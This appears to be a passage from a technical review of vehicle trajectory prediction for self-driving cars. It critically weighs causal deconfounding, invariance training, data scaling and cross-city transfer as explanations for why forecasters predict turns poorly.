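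Open-loop scores cannot reveal this fault, because the recorded drivers were reacting to one another and the conditional model fits those recordings best. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka propose checking whether the later part of the robot's plan affects the forecast of the driver's earlier movements. It should not, because a driver cannot react to something the robot has not done yet. Trajectron++ failed this check when tested on nuScenes with Shapley values.

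*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the same point about a left turn at an intersection. Waiting, creeping forward and accelerating each change how the other drivers respond, and accepting actions as input is not enough for a model to identify the response to an action nobody took. A planner therefore needs causal reasoning about its own turn, which is a different problem from forecasting another vehicle's turn from its past motion.

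### Equal weights as a way of rebalancing the data

One reply to the objection is that a network may not have learned the right forecast of 0.6. If it was trained on few junctions, its forecast may fall somewhere between 0.6 and the overall figure of 0.227. *Beyond Patterns* describes this skew towards common scenarios, but the adjustment cannot correct a wrong forecast, because it only reweights the forecasts for each kind of road.

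Equal weights can still help with scarce data, though this benefit is unrelated to do(X). In the example, 0.31 is the share of slowing vehicles that would turn if half of them were at junctions. Counting each slowing vehicle at a junction 1.8 times, which raises the count of such vehicles from 500 to 900, gives the same figure. This is reweighting, a standard remedy for scarce data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) similarly finds that robust learning, which trains a model to do well in the worst of several environments, amounts to minimising a weighted average of the errors in each.

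The two camps still differ in whether they reweight by road or by turn. Giving junctions more weight leaves the forecast at a junction unchanged, because turning and non-turning vehicles there gain the same weight. Giving turns more weight changes the forecast. If the 318 turning vehicles in the example get the same total weight as the 1,082 others, the apparent chance of a turn at a junction rises from 0.6 to 0.84. Balancing by road therefore has an advantage when a model's probabilities matter, but like resampling, it adds no new examples of turns.

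### What "deconfounded" networks compute

Computing the adjustment exactly requires one forecast for every context, so many networks use a shortcut. *Causal-LLaVA* (2025), a method for reducing false details in the output of models that take both images and text, gives it as

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) \approx \text{Softmax}\big(f(x, \mathbb{E}_z[z])\big)$$

z is a vector for one context, and 𝔼[z] is the average of these vectors. The network makes one forecast from the average context instead of averaging the forecasts for all contexts. In the example, it would receive a road that is one tenth junction. If the average vector is the same for every input, the network could have learned an equivalent constant without any causal theory. Networks that let the weights in the average depend on the input, such as that of Ge and colleagues, avoid a constant average but no longer follow the formula.

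Tang and colleagues built every version of *CausalVAD* with contexts taken from the recordings. In other fields, researchers have replaced such contexts with random vectors, with mixed results:

- In *Towards Deconfounded Image-Text Matching with Causal Inference* (2024), a network with random vectors still beat the base model. The paper takes this as evidence that random vectors also reduce bias in the data. A simpler explanation is that the extra layers help by themselves.
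- In *Towards Context-Aware Emotion Recognition Debiasing from a Causal Demystification Perspective* (2024), random vectors lowered the performance of two networks by an average of 3.56 and 3.84 per cent.
- In *Dual Causal Inference* (2026), they lowered accuracy on a set of medical questions from 82.5 to 76.5 per cent.

The last two results show that the content of the vectors can matter, but not that the content helps by removing confounding, because a summary of typical scenes could also help an ordinary network.

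### Destinations and local customs

A better argument for causal methods is that some confounders, such as the driver's destination, are missing from the model's inputs. Suppose destination alone decides who turns at a junction, and the 30 per cent of drivers who want to turn all slow down first. Another 20 per cent of all drivers slow down for other reasons, so half the drivers slow down and 60 per cent of those turn, as before. Forcing every driver to slow down would result in only 30 per cent turning, because slowing does not change where anyone is going.

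The probability of a turn is therefore 0.6 given slowing and 0.3 given do(slowing), even with the map held fixed. For a forecaster in the same town, 0.6 is still correct, because slowing is evidence of the driver's intention and a forecast based on do(slowing) would ignore it.

Suppose that drivers in another town slow down at every junction out of local custom, and only 30 per cent of slowing vehicles turn. A network that learned a turning probability of 0.6 would forecast twice as many turns in that town as occur. The causal probability, 0.3, would be correct there but wrong in the old town.

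Averaging over maps cannot produce that figure, because the map does not show destinations. *C2INet* (2024), a trajectory predictor that treats environmental influences as often unobservable, estimates the confounder from the history X instead. *Comment: Reflections on the Deconfounder* (2019), which analyzes a statistical method that infers hidden confounders from the observed causes, shows that the same variables cannot serve both as measurements of the confounder and as the causes whose effects the researcher wants to estimate. For example, a network that infers "wants to turn" from slowing classes every slowing vehicle as wanting to turn, so it has no data on how often slowing vehicles that do not want to turn end up turning, which the adjustment formula requires.

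*Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023), a survey of causal methods, notes that backdoor adjustment is hard to apply directly in machine learning because the confounder is unobserved. Researchers often assume that its values are all equally likely, or estimate their frequencies from the training data.

### Whether causal relations carry over to new places

The example of the two towns illustrates a more general idea, invariant causal prediction. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) describes it as a method for identifying inputs whose relationship with the outcome stays the same across environments. The direct causes of an outcome should have this property, as long as the mechanism that produces the outcome does not change.

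This idea supports using the map, but not averaging over it. In the causal graph of *Beyond Patterns*, the direct causes of the future path are the history, the map and the traffic, so P(Y | X, S, T) is the stable quantity. An ordinary predictor is already trained to estimate it. The adjusted forecast is less stable because it depends on the mix of roads. If 30 per cent of a city's roads were junctions instead of 10 per cent, the adjusted figure for a slowing vehicle would rise from 0.078 to 0.194, while the separate figures of 0.6 for junctions and 0.02 for other roads would stay the same.

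Adjusting for a confounder makes more sense when its link to the outcome is an accident of the data. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) gives the example of texts in which gender and location happen to be correlated. A classifier adjusted for the confounder stays reliable if that correlation changes. The link between junctions and turns is not accidental.

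*CILF* applies invariance to vehicle trajectories more directly. It trains on several recording sites and adds a penalty taken from *Invariant Risk Minimization*:

$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \Big[ L_s + \lambda \,\lVert \nabla_\Theta L_s \rVert^2 \Big]$$

Here 𝒮 is the set of sites, L_s is the forecasting error at site s, and Θ is the decoder. The gradient is zero at a site when no small change to the decoder would lower the error there, so the penalty favours features for which one decoder suits every site. *CILF* applies the penalty to the part of the network that encodes the target's history, which assumes that physical laws and driving habits are the same everywhere. This is a safe assumption for physical laws, but driving habits can vary with local custom. Average error fell by 1 to 4 per cent at a junction the models had not trained on.

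Invariance has a mixed record elsewhere. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested it on 16 tasks with tabular data, such as predicting diabetes or income. In all 16, models that used every input were more accurate in new domains than models that used only inputs with a causal influence on the outcome. Special causal training methods, including invariant risk minimisation, did no better. Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory is sound but its assumptions rarely hold in such data.

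Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked again at three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the supposedly causal inputs were the ones whose relationship with the outcome had changed most, which suggests wrong labels or hidden confounders. Many non-causal inputs had stayed stable. They then generated data from

$$y = a x + s\, \mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \text{noise}$$

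where x is the cause, r holds the non-causal inputs, and s is 1 in training. A model with all the inputs won when s was still 1 in testing, and the model with only x won when s was −1. Causal inputs therefore pay off when the other relationships change a lot, and cost accuracy when they do not.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why ordinary training often does better than methods based on causal invariance on realistic benchmarks. The training environments usually don't reveal which inputs are invariant, and the invariant inputs may predict the outcome poorly. For linear models, they prove that a small labelled sample from the new environment can help choose between candidate models, but only if the candidates' errors there differ by enough. The required difference shrinks in proportion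 to 1/n for n samples. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful when conditions change a lot.

Training for invariance can also fail in the cases it was designed for. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that in a non-linear setting it can fail badly unless the test data resemble the training data. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) proves that classifiers cannot, in general, generalise to a new place if the invariant features there take values outside the range seen in training.

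Guo and colleagues tested an invariance check on artificial driving scenes with sunny, rainy and night-time versions. Their planner braked for billboards only in sunshine and for mailboxes in every condition, and both habits were false dependencies. The check caught the billboards but missed the mailboxes, because the response to mailboxes was the same in every condition. It also wrongly flagged pedestrians, because the planner was rightly more cautious around them at night. It found 20 per cent of the false dependencies, and only 11 per cent of its flags were correct. Such a check would also miss a misleading pattern that held in every recorded city.

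## Whether turns are badly predicted because they are rare or because they are hard

Causal adjustment and rebalancing both assume that a better-trained network would forecast turns well. But some turns may be unpredictable because nothing in the model's inputs shows that the driver is about to turn. Training on more examples of such turns would not remove that uncertainty.

A simple formula separates a shortage of examples from a future that the inputs do not settle. If nₘ is the number of training examples of manoeuvre m, the forecasting error is roughly

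$$E_m = F_m + \frac{B_m}{n_m^{\,c}}$$

Fₘ is the error that remains with unlimited data. Bₘ sets the size of the extra error from having too few examples, and c sets how quickly it shrinks as examples accumulate.

Suppose a model's error is 0.6 m on straight paths and 1.0 m on turns, with c = 0.5. If both have a floor of 0.5 m and turns are worse only because they have fewer examples, a hundred times as much data would cut the errors to 0.51 m and 0.55 m, nearly closing the gap. If the floor for turns is 0.9 m, the same data would cut the errors to 0.51 m and 0.91 m, leaving the gap at 0.4 m.

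Rarity can also raise the lowest loss a model can reach on turns. Suppose 5 of every 100 drivers who look identical to the model turn left. The best possible forecast gives a left turn a probability of 5 per cent. Its likelihood loss is ln 20, or 3.0, for each driver who turns and 0.05 for each driver who doesn't, however much data the model has trained on. Oversampling turns until the forecast reached 50 per cent would make the loss 0.69 for every driver, up from an average of 0.20. An input that revealed the driver's intention, such as an indicator light, would remove the loss. So if a model still predicts turns worse than other movements after training on more data, that does not prove that turning is a complicated movement, because turning may just be unusual for drivers in that position.

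Many long-tail test sets cannot separate rarity from difficulty as causes of error, because researchers fill them with the cases with the largest errors. The score Lian and colleagues use also includes how unusual the endpoint is, but it still doesn't show which of the two caused the error.

### Left turns and right turns

On Argoverse, all three forecasters that Schmidt and colleagues tested had larger errors on right turns than on left turns. Right turns should be simpler, because Argoverse and Waymo both come from places where traffic keeps to the right. Schmidt and colleagues assume the errors are larger because both datasets contain fewer right turns than left turns for training.

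On Waymo, LaneGCN's errors were slightly lower on right turns. If scarcity alone decided the order, they should have been higher there too.

This doesn't refute the explanation. Having fewer examples matters less as a dataset grows, so the simpler manoeuvre should eventually be predicted more accurately, and Waymo has many more turns than Argoverse. But an explanation that combines scarcity and difficulty this freely could fit whichever turn was predicted better. The Waymo evidence is also just a 0.04 m difference for one model, whose errors on that dataset are suspiciously low. A better test, which Schmidt and colleagues did not run, would be to remove left turns from Argoverse's training data until they were as scarce as right turns, then retrain.

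For lane changes, they point to difficulty rather than rarity. On Argoverse, LaneGCN predicted left lane changes worse than right ones. They suggest that drivers usually move right for a predictable reason, such as an exit ramp, and more often move left for an arbitrary one, such as a slow car ahead. That is plausible too, but they did not test it either.

### A common case that is hard and a rare case that is easy

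Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues give cleaner examples of both causes, although neither example is a turn. Besides MotionCNN and the constant-velocity rule, they tested an LSTM, a network that reads the history one step at a time. Their LSTM receives no map or neighbours and makes a single prediction. They trained it on all of Waymo's trajectories, whereas MotionCNN's developers had used only the roughly 7 per cent that Waymo selects for its challenge. The table gives minADE in metres for vehicles.

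| Vehicle's behaviour | Share of all trajectories | Share of selected trajectories | Constant velocity | LSTM | MotionCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays still | 53% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Still, then moves off | 18% | 0.08% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 1.06 |
| Straight path | not given | not given | 2.87 | 1.55 | 1.34 |
| Non-straight path | not given | not given | 2.75 | 1.69 | 1.30 |

Vehicles that stay parked are about the easiest to forecast. MotionCNN, which had almost none in its training data, still misplaced them by 0.63 m on average and by 1.86 m at the end of the path. The LSTM, which was trained on many parked vehicles, had an error of 0.03 m.

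Vehicles that stand still and then move off show the reverse. They made up 18 per cent of the LSTM's training data, yet its error on them was no lower than that of a rule that predicts they will stay still. The history of a stationary car contains no sign of when it will start, so more recordings of the same kind would probably not help. Giving the model the state of the traffic lights or the movement of the car in front might help.

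The results for straight and non-straight paths can't show that turns become as easy as straight driving once a model has trained on enough of them. MotionCNN did slightly better on non-straight paths after training on Waymo's selection, which favours vehicles that do not drive straight. That fits the rarity explanation, although the LSTM did 9 per cent worse on those paths. But the constant-velocity rule, which can't predict a turn, also had a lower error on non-straight paths. The straight group probably contains faster vehicles or larger changes of speed, which can produce bigger errors than a slow turn. The "non-straight" label also covers any departure from a straight line, including gentle bends.

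### Turns that the history does not announce

Khandelwal and colleagues picked out a set of "blind turns" from Argoverse. In these cases the vehicle drives straight throughout its history and only then turns or changes lane, so the past determines the future least. WIMP's endpoint error on them is about three times its average. Khandelwal and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how much of this error comes from not knowing the driver's route.

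WIMP forecasts along a reference path, a chain of lane centre lines. It normally chooses the chain that best matches the vehicle's history, which for a blind turn may well be the lane straight ahead. When the researchers instead picked the best path after seeing where the vehicle went (the "oracle" version), the minFDE on blind turns fell from 3.52 m to 2.46 m and the miss rate from 49 to 33 per cent.

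Revealing the lane therefore removed 1.06 m of the 2.38 m by which the error on blind turns exceeds the average, or about 45 per cent. The true share is probably smaller, because the oracle would also have helped on ordinary cases. Some of the 1.06 m was also avoidable without the oracle, because a better model could have inferred some of the routes from the car's position in a turning lane.

Even with the lane known, WIMP's error of 2.46 m is more than twice its ordinary error. It is still uncertain when the driver will brake and how fast they will take the corner. WIMP may also have had too few such turns to learn from. And it uses the reference path only as guidance, since it learns to make some of its six forecasts independently of that path.

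Extra inputs can lower the error without any extra training examples. When WIMP was trained on the same recordings with different inputs, its minFDE on the whole validation set was 1.70 m with neither map nor neighbours, 1.38 m with only the map, 1.39 m with only the neighbours and 1.14 m with both.

### What happens to turns as the data grow

The most direct test is to add training data and see how the gap in error between turns and other driving changes. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a planner at NVIDIA on amounts of driving ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours, and tested it in regions where it had not trained. The planner receives a front-camera image, the car's speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and the coming manoeuvre with its distance and angle, so it does not have to predict whether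 the car will turn. The table gives the error at the end of a three-second path.

| Manoeuvre | Share of data | Error, 4,096 hours | Error, 8,192 hours | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping lane | 91.8% | 0.903 m | 0.880 m | 2.5% |
| Changing lane | 3.0% | 1.583 m | 1.543 m | 2.5% |
| Turning | 5.2% | 1.793 m | 1.731 m | 3.5% |

Doubling the data improved predictions slightly more for turns than for lane keeping, but the error on turns remained about twice as large. The curves that Naumann and colleagues fitted to all ten dataset sizes imply that this ratio was also close to two with 16 hours of data. Both errors fell by about 40 per cent as the data grew 512-fold.

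The same curves also let us compare the manoeuvres at equal amounts of data. At 8,192 hours, the training data included about 426 hours of turning, and the turning error was 1.73 m. A dataset of about 460 hours contains that much lane keeping, and the fitted curve gives a lane-keeping error of about 1.0 m at that size. The smaller number of turns therefore accounts for only about 0.12 m of the 0.85 m gap at 8,192 hours.

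That calculation depends on the fit, and it does not remove every effect of rarity, because turns were still a small share of the planner's training data and so training still favoured lane keeping. The "turning" label also covers every point where a lane splits into several onward lanes, which could include driving straight through a junction, so genuine turns may be harder to predict than the table suggests.

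Naumann and colleagues found that their planner's progress on turns began to level off at 8,192 hours of training data, but the inputs did not set this limit. With a larger image network, the planner reached the same error on turns with about 2,600 hours. Adding left and right cameras to the smaller network, at 512 hours, reduced errors on turns and lane changes by 4 to 5 per cent and left errors on lane keeping unchanged. DiffusionDrive, which also receives a driving command, had an average error only 9 per cent higher on turns in nuScenes. Much of the apparent difficulty of turning can therefore come from the limits of one network.

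Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found a much stronger effect of rarity. They collected 4 million driving clips, about 30,000 hours, and sorted them into 23 scenario types. Over the whole collection, the average error scaled as the amount of data to the power −0.188, so doubling the data cut the error by about 12 per cent.

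They then took two types on which their planner did badly and added examples of each, keeping the total at 2 million clips. Judging by the types' labels, one involves a lane change towards a side road and the other a move from a side road onto a main road.

| Scenario type | Clips of this type | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change towards a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
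| Side road to main road | 643 | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

Roughly quadrupling the examples cut the error by a third in one scenario and a quarter in the other. According to the power law, quadrupling the entire dataset would have cut the average error by 23 per cent. Adding fewer than 17,000 well-chosen clips, under 1 per cent of the total, cut the error in these scenarios by at least as much. The clips were new recordings, which may be why they helped far more than resampling and similar remedies did for QCNet, whose results on rare cases improved by 1 to 3 per cent.

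The NVIDIA result and this one are compatible if extra training data reduces error sharply at first and then by less and less. The clips last about 27 seconds on average, so the two scenario types began with roughly 37 hours and 5 hours of driving, whereas NVIDIA's planner had hundreds of hours of turns. If so, scarcity should matter a great deal in nuScenes, where 5.5 hours of driving contain perhaps half an hour of turning. However, the point at which the gains level off will differ between networks, and neither of the two scenario types is an ordinary turn at a junction.

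Counting examples of one manoeuvre can also overstate how rare it is. Zheng and colleagues trained a planner on every type of clip except one they call "wait turn". With 50,000 clips, the planner's error was clearly larger on wait turns than on similar types it had trained on. With 2 million, the difference was much smaller. They attribute this to the planner combining what it had learned about turning with what it had learned about queuing at red lights.

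Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* covers far more driving, 447,000 hours, but does not break down results by manoeuvre. The training loss followed a power law plus a constant. The constant could reflect the part of human driving that nobody can predict from these inputs. The report also lists less fundamental causes, including too small a dataset, overlapping training examples and limited inputs from the perception software. For a given amount of computing, the best forecasting model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed more data. One suggested reason is that most recordings show straight driving, so a model needs many recordings to learn the less common manoeuvres.

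Some developers already treat turns as underrepresented in training data and add more of them. *FPD-Drive* (2026) describes a planner trained on about 240,000 original scenes, and its developers added 158,800 generated scenes to train a stronger version. About 96,400 of the generated scenes were for right-turn commands, 60,600 for left-turn commands and only 1,800 for driving straight.

### Measuring the floor with several networks

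Another approach estimates the irreducible error of each forecast separately. *Unravelling uncertainty in trajectory prediction using a non-parametric approach* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from information missing from the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having seen too few similar cases. Only epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data of the same kind.

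They trained seven copies of one network, UQnet, from different random starting points. Each copy divides the road ahead into small squares and gives the probability that the vehicle will be in each square three seconds later. If pᵢ is the forecast of copy i, p̄ the average forecast and N the number of copies, then

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

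H is entropy, which is larger when a forecast spreads its probability more widely, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose a vehicle approaches a fork. If every copy gives each branch a probability of 50 per cent, the forecasts are identical and all the uncertainty (ln 2, or 0.69) is aleatoric. If half the copies give the left branch a probability of 100 per cent and the other half give the right branch 100 per cent, the average forecast is still 50 per cent for each, but all the uncertainty is epistemic because it comes entirely from differences between the copies' forecasts.

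A forecast with entropy H must also have a variance of at least e^H/(2πe) in each direction. The typical entropy in the tests was about 2.5, which gives a minimum variance of 0.71 m². Of this, 0.49 m² comes from blur that Li and colleagues deliberately added to the training labels. The remaining 0.22 m² corresponds to an error of about 0.5 m.

On INTERACTION, the aleatoric part had a similar distribution in familiar and unfamiliar places, while the epistemic part was clearly larger in the unfamiliar ones. Three examples had low epistemic but high aleatoric uncertainty:

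- At a junction, a vehicle could take either of two routes, and the drone recordings did not show its indicator lights.
- A vehicle was making a U-turn behind a larger one, and its exact path depended on the driver.
- A car travelling at 79 km/h was catching up with a much slower car in the next lane, and might or might not overtake.

Li and colleagues expect data on indicator lights to settle cases like the junction, but not the other two. Most of the cases with high epistemic uncertainty involved vehicles approaching a motorway exit at high speed, a situation missing from the training data. Li and colleagues conclude that more complex models given only trajectories and maps are unlikely to improve forecasts much in familiar situations.

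That conclusion depends on how well the seven copies use their inputs. If they all fail to use the lane markings in the same way, they will produce the same vague forecast, and the method will count error that better training could fix as aleatoric uncertainty. This matters most for turns, because one proposed reason that forecasters miss them is that they don't use the scene enough. Li and colleagues also give no separate figures for turns, so their three examples show that some turning paths are hard to predict from these data, but not what share of the error on turns is unavoidable.

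## What links these faults to failures in new places and on the road

If skewed data or spurious correlations cause the errors on turns, predictors should also do worse wherever roads and driving differ from their training recordings, and some of those errors should lead to crashes. Researchers have measured how much accuracy predictors lose on new datasets, in new cities and on artificially altered roads, but their explanations for the loss are mostly inferences. US recall reports describe two cases in which a self-driving system misjudged another vehicle's motion before a collision, but neither report gives a cause for the misjudgement.

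### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, converted nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo's recordings into one format, so that a predictor could train on one dataset and forecast in another. Every case had two seconds of history and a six-second forecast, and every target was a vehicle. Their score adds a penalty to minFDE,

$$\text{score} = \text{minFDE} + (1-p)^2$$

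where p is the probability that the predictor gave to the path nearest the recording. The penalty is never more than 1, so most of a large score is distance. The table gives the scores of MTR, the largest of the three predictors they tested.

| Training data | Training cases | Score on nuScenes | Score on Argoverse 2 | Score on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
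| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

Each column compares training datasets on the same test cases. On Argoverse 2, MTR's error was 75 per cent higher after training on Waymo than after training on Argoverse 2, although Waymo supplied ten times as many cases. Training on nuScenes instead of Argoverse 2 more than doubled the error. The other two predictors, Wayformer and AutoBot, also did worse on every dataset they had not trained on.

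The number of cases does not explain all of this. Feng and colleagues repeated the test with AutoBot, using 30,000 cases from each dataset, and the error on Argoverse 2 was still 39 per cent higher after training on Waymo than after training on Argoverse 2. Models trained on Waymo still transferred best, and models trained on nuScenes worst. Feng and colleagues attribute this to Waymo's greater variety, since it has about twice the share of turns and more cases that a Kalman filter forecasts badly. That fits the view that skewed data harm transfer, but the datasets also differ in their cities, maps and annotation, and nobody changed the share of turns while keeping the rest the same.

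The best evidence on turns comes from splitting MTR's nuScenes scores by path shape.

| Path shape | Trained on nuScenes | Trained on all three | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 2.15 | 2.23 | +4% |
| Straight | 2.58 | 2.31 | −10% |
| Left turn | 4.85 | 2.82 | −42% |
| Right turn | 4.82 | 3.53 | −27% |
| Left U-turn | 5.17 | 2.10 | −59% |
| Right U-turn | 8.13 | 2.98 | −63% |

MTR's score was 88 per cent worse on left turns than on straight paths when it trained on nuScenes alone, and 22 per cent worse when it trained on all three datasets. The U-turn figures are less reliable because the datasets contain very few U-turns. NVIDIA's planner, by contrast, remained about twice as inaccurate on turns as on lane keeping however much data it trained on. The difference may be because Feng and colleagues added recordings from other companies and cities, which brought more variety as well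 as more hours. It may also be because MTR had to work out where each car was going, whereas NVIDIA's planner received the route.

To rule out differences in recording and annotation, Feng and colleagues also trained AutoBot on 10,000 cases from each of three cities in a single dataset, nuPlan.

| Training city | Score in Pittsburgh | Score in Boston | Score in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
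| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

AutoBot did best in the city where it had trained. The side of the road may explain part of the loss elsewhere, since people drive on the left in Singapore and *C2INet* points out that turning paths differ with the side of the road. It cannot explain all of it, because AutoBot's score in Pittsburgh was 71 per cent worse after training in Boston, where people also drive on the right. From Pittsburgh to Boston, the loss was only 23 per cent. The planner DrivoR did no worse when Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from its training data, but those data still covered other cities. Feng and colleagues did not split the city scores by manoeuvre, so it is unknown whether turns account for more than their share of the loss.

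### How much causal methods recover

Zhenyu Zong, Yuchen Wang and colleagues designed a predictor for cities it has never trained on. In their example, a predictor forecasts a right turn correctly in its training city and fails in another city where the lanes have a different width and alignment. The method of Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, works as follows:

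1. The network encodes the lane map as vectors. It treats half of each vector as knowledge that holds in every city and the other half as local detail.
2. It makes a copy in which random numbers replace the local half.
3. It forecasts from both versions, and an extra loss penalises any difference between the two forecasts. The network therefore learns to do without the local half.
4. Six small motion models, based on how a two-wheeled vehicle steers, each produce a rough path from the car's present position, heading and speed. The network then refines these paths using the scene.

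*CILF*, which penalises features that need a different decoder at each recording site, was also trained on three sites from INTERACTION and tested on another dataset, NGSIM, which contains recordings from two US motorways and a street in Los Angeles. The table gives the average error along the path in metres. Zong and colleagues report this error for the best of six paths and compare their model with Wayformer, the most accurate of eight competing models on this measure. The other comparison is between the same network trained with and without *CILF*.

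| Training data | Test data | Compared model | Error | Error with causal method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, Pittsburgh only | nuScenes | Wayformer | 1.036 | 0.897 | 13% |
| A tenth of Waymo | nuPlan | Wayformer | 0.745 | 0.720 | 3% |
| INTERACTION | NGSIM | S-LSTM | 3.42 | 3.27 | 4% |
| INTERACTION | NGSIM | CS-LSTM | 3.60 | 3.50 | 3% |
| INTERACTION | NGSIM | MFP | 3.58 | 3.54 | 1% |

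Only the *CILF* results allow a rough estimate of how much of the transfer loss the method recovered. Without *CILF*, the three networks had an average error of about 1.2 m at their training sites and 3.4 to 3.6 m on NGSIM. The method recovered between 2 and 7 per cent of that difference. Motorway traffic is faster than roundabout traffic, so part of the difference probably comes from harder test data and not from the change of location.

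In a test on roundabouts, *CILF* also cut the average error more at the training sites (7 to 13 per cent) than at the one left out of training (1 to 3 per cent). A method that removed correlations specific to each site should have had its largest effect at the new site, so the gains look more like a general improvement in training than the removal of those correlations.

Zong and colleagues do not report how their model performs in the cities where it trained, so nobody can calculate what share of the performance lost in new cities it recovers. Its large lead in the first test is less certain than it looks, because the test has only 150 scenarios. The model's miss rate was 0.398, against 0.465 for the next best model, a difference of about ten scenarios. The lead nearly disappeared when the training data came from Waymo's six cities instead of one, which suggests that more varied recordings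 provide much of the same benefit.

They also repeated the nuScenes test with parts of their model removed. The error was 0.85 m with every part, 1.03 m without the split map vectors, 1.01 m without the motion models and 1.48 m without either. The causal part (the split map vectors) and the physics (the motion models) therefore reduced the error about equally. As with *Beyond Patterns*, the version without the new parts did worse than an ordinary predictor, which makes the drop in error hard to interpret.

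It is also an assumption that half of the map vector is "domain-invariant". In the nuScenes test, all the training data came from Pittsburgh, so the network had no examples of how maps differ between cities. The random numbers stand in for that variation. Training this way may simply make the network less dependent on fine detail, as randomly hiding inputs does. Zong and colleagues show four example turns in nuScenes on which their forecasts follow the road better than those of competing models, but they don't report errors for turns as a group.

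*C2INet* addresses the related problem that a network trained on one place after another gets worse at the earlier ones. It stores a few artificial histories typical of each place and uses them in later training to keep its estimates of the hidden context there from drifting. After training on five pedestrian scenes in sequence, a network called STGAT had an average error of 0.96 m over all five, and 0.86 m with *C2INet*. The subtraction method of Chen and colleagues had a lower error, 0.83 m. On drone recordings of a university campus, *C2INet* improved the forecasts by 1.5 to 7 per cent. These scores are for places the network had already trained on, so they measure how well it retains what it learned, not how well it predicts in new places.

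The district tests in *Beyond Patterns* come closer to answering the question, but they do not include the same network without its causal parts. None of these studies reports separate errors for turns in an unseen city, so the claim that causal methods improve turn forecasts in new places is an inference from small average gains and a few pictures.

### Bending the road

A new city changes many things at once. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, changed only the shape of the road and the motion that goes with it. They took recorded Argoverse scenes and altered them in these steps:

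1. They left the road as it was up to 5 m ahead of the car and moved every map point beyond that sideways, by an amount f that depends on its distance ahead:

$$(s_x,\, s_y) \rightarrow (s_x,\, s_y + f(s_x - 5))$$

2. They moved the tracks of the other vehicles in the same way.
3. They calculated the highest speed at which a car could take the sharpest part of the new road, which for a radius R is

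$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g R}$$

   with friction μ = 0.7 and gravity g. If the car's history was faster than that, they slowed it down.
4. They tried up to 60 versions of each scene, with a single bend, two opposite bends or a winding road, and kept the one that sent the largest share of the predicted path off the road.

In one of their single-bend examples, f is 0.002 times the cube of the distance into the bend for the first 10 m, after which the road continues straight in its new direction. The road is shifted sideways by 2 m at 15 m ahead and by 14 m at 35 m ahead. Its tightest radius is about 13 m, which gives a speed limit of 9.3 metres per second, or 34 km/h.

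The table gives the percentage of scenes with at least one predicted position off the road. The last row is for a rule-based model that follows the lane centre within the limits of how a car can move.

| Predictor | Original road | Single bend | Double bend | Winding road | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2% | 77% | 76% | 80% | 82% |
| WIMP | 1% | 46% | 50% | 58% | 63% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 40% | 60% | 62% | 66% |
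| Lane-following rule | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rule never left the road, so the altered scenes were drivable and the lane map contained everything needed to stay on the road. The percentages count the scenes for which a search could find a bend on which LaneGCN fails, so they do not mean that it fails on two thirds of bends. The figure was 8 per cent with the gentlest bends and rose steadily as the bends became sharper.

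Bahari and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the predictors failed because they rely on the vehicle's past trajectory, as Ben-Younes and colleagues also argue. In the altered scenes, that trajectory lies on the unchanged stretch of road, so it contains almost no sign of the bend, as in the "blind turns" that Khandelwal and colleagues collected. Sharp bends are also rare in the training data, which could explain the same failures.

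Training LaneGCN further on a mixture of original and altered scenes reduced the share of failures from 66 to 46 per cent without changing its errors on the original scenes. LaneGCN can therefore learn to use the road better than it did. This result does not show which explanation is right, and neither do the extra curves in the training data for NVIDIA's 2016 steering network.

The predictors left the road more often on left bends than on right ones. Bahari and colleagues think this could come from a bias in the dataset, but road geometry could also explain it. People drive on the right in the Argoverse cities, so a forecast that goes straight where the road bends left crosses the nearby edge of the road almost at once. Where the road bends right, the same forecast first crosses the oncoming lanes, which still count as road. A predictor that went straight equally often on both kinds of bend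 would therefore leave the road more often on left bends.

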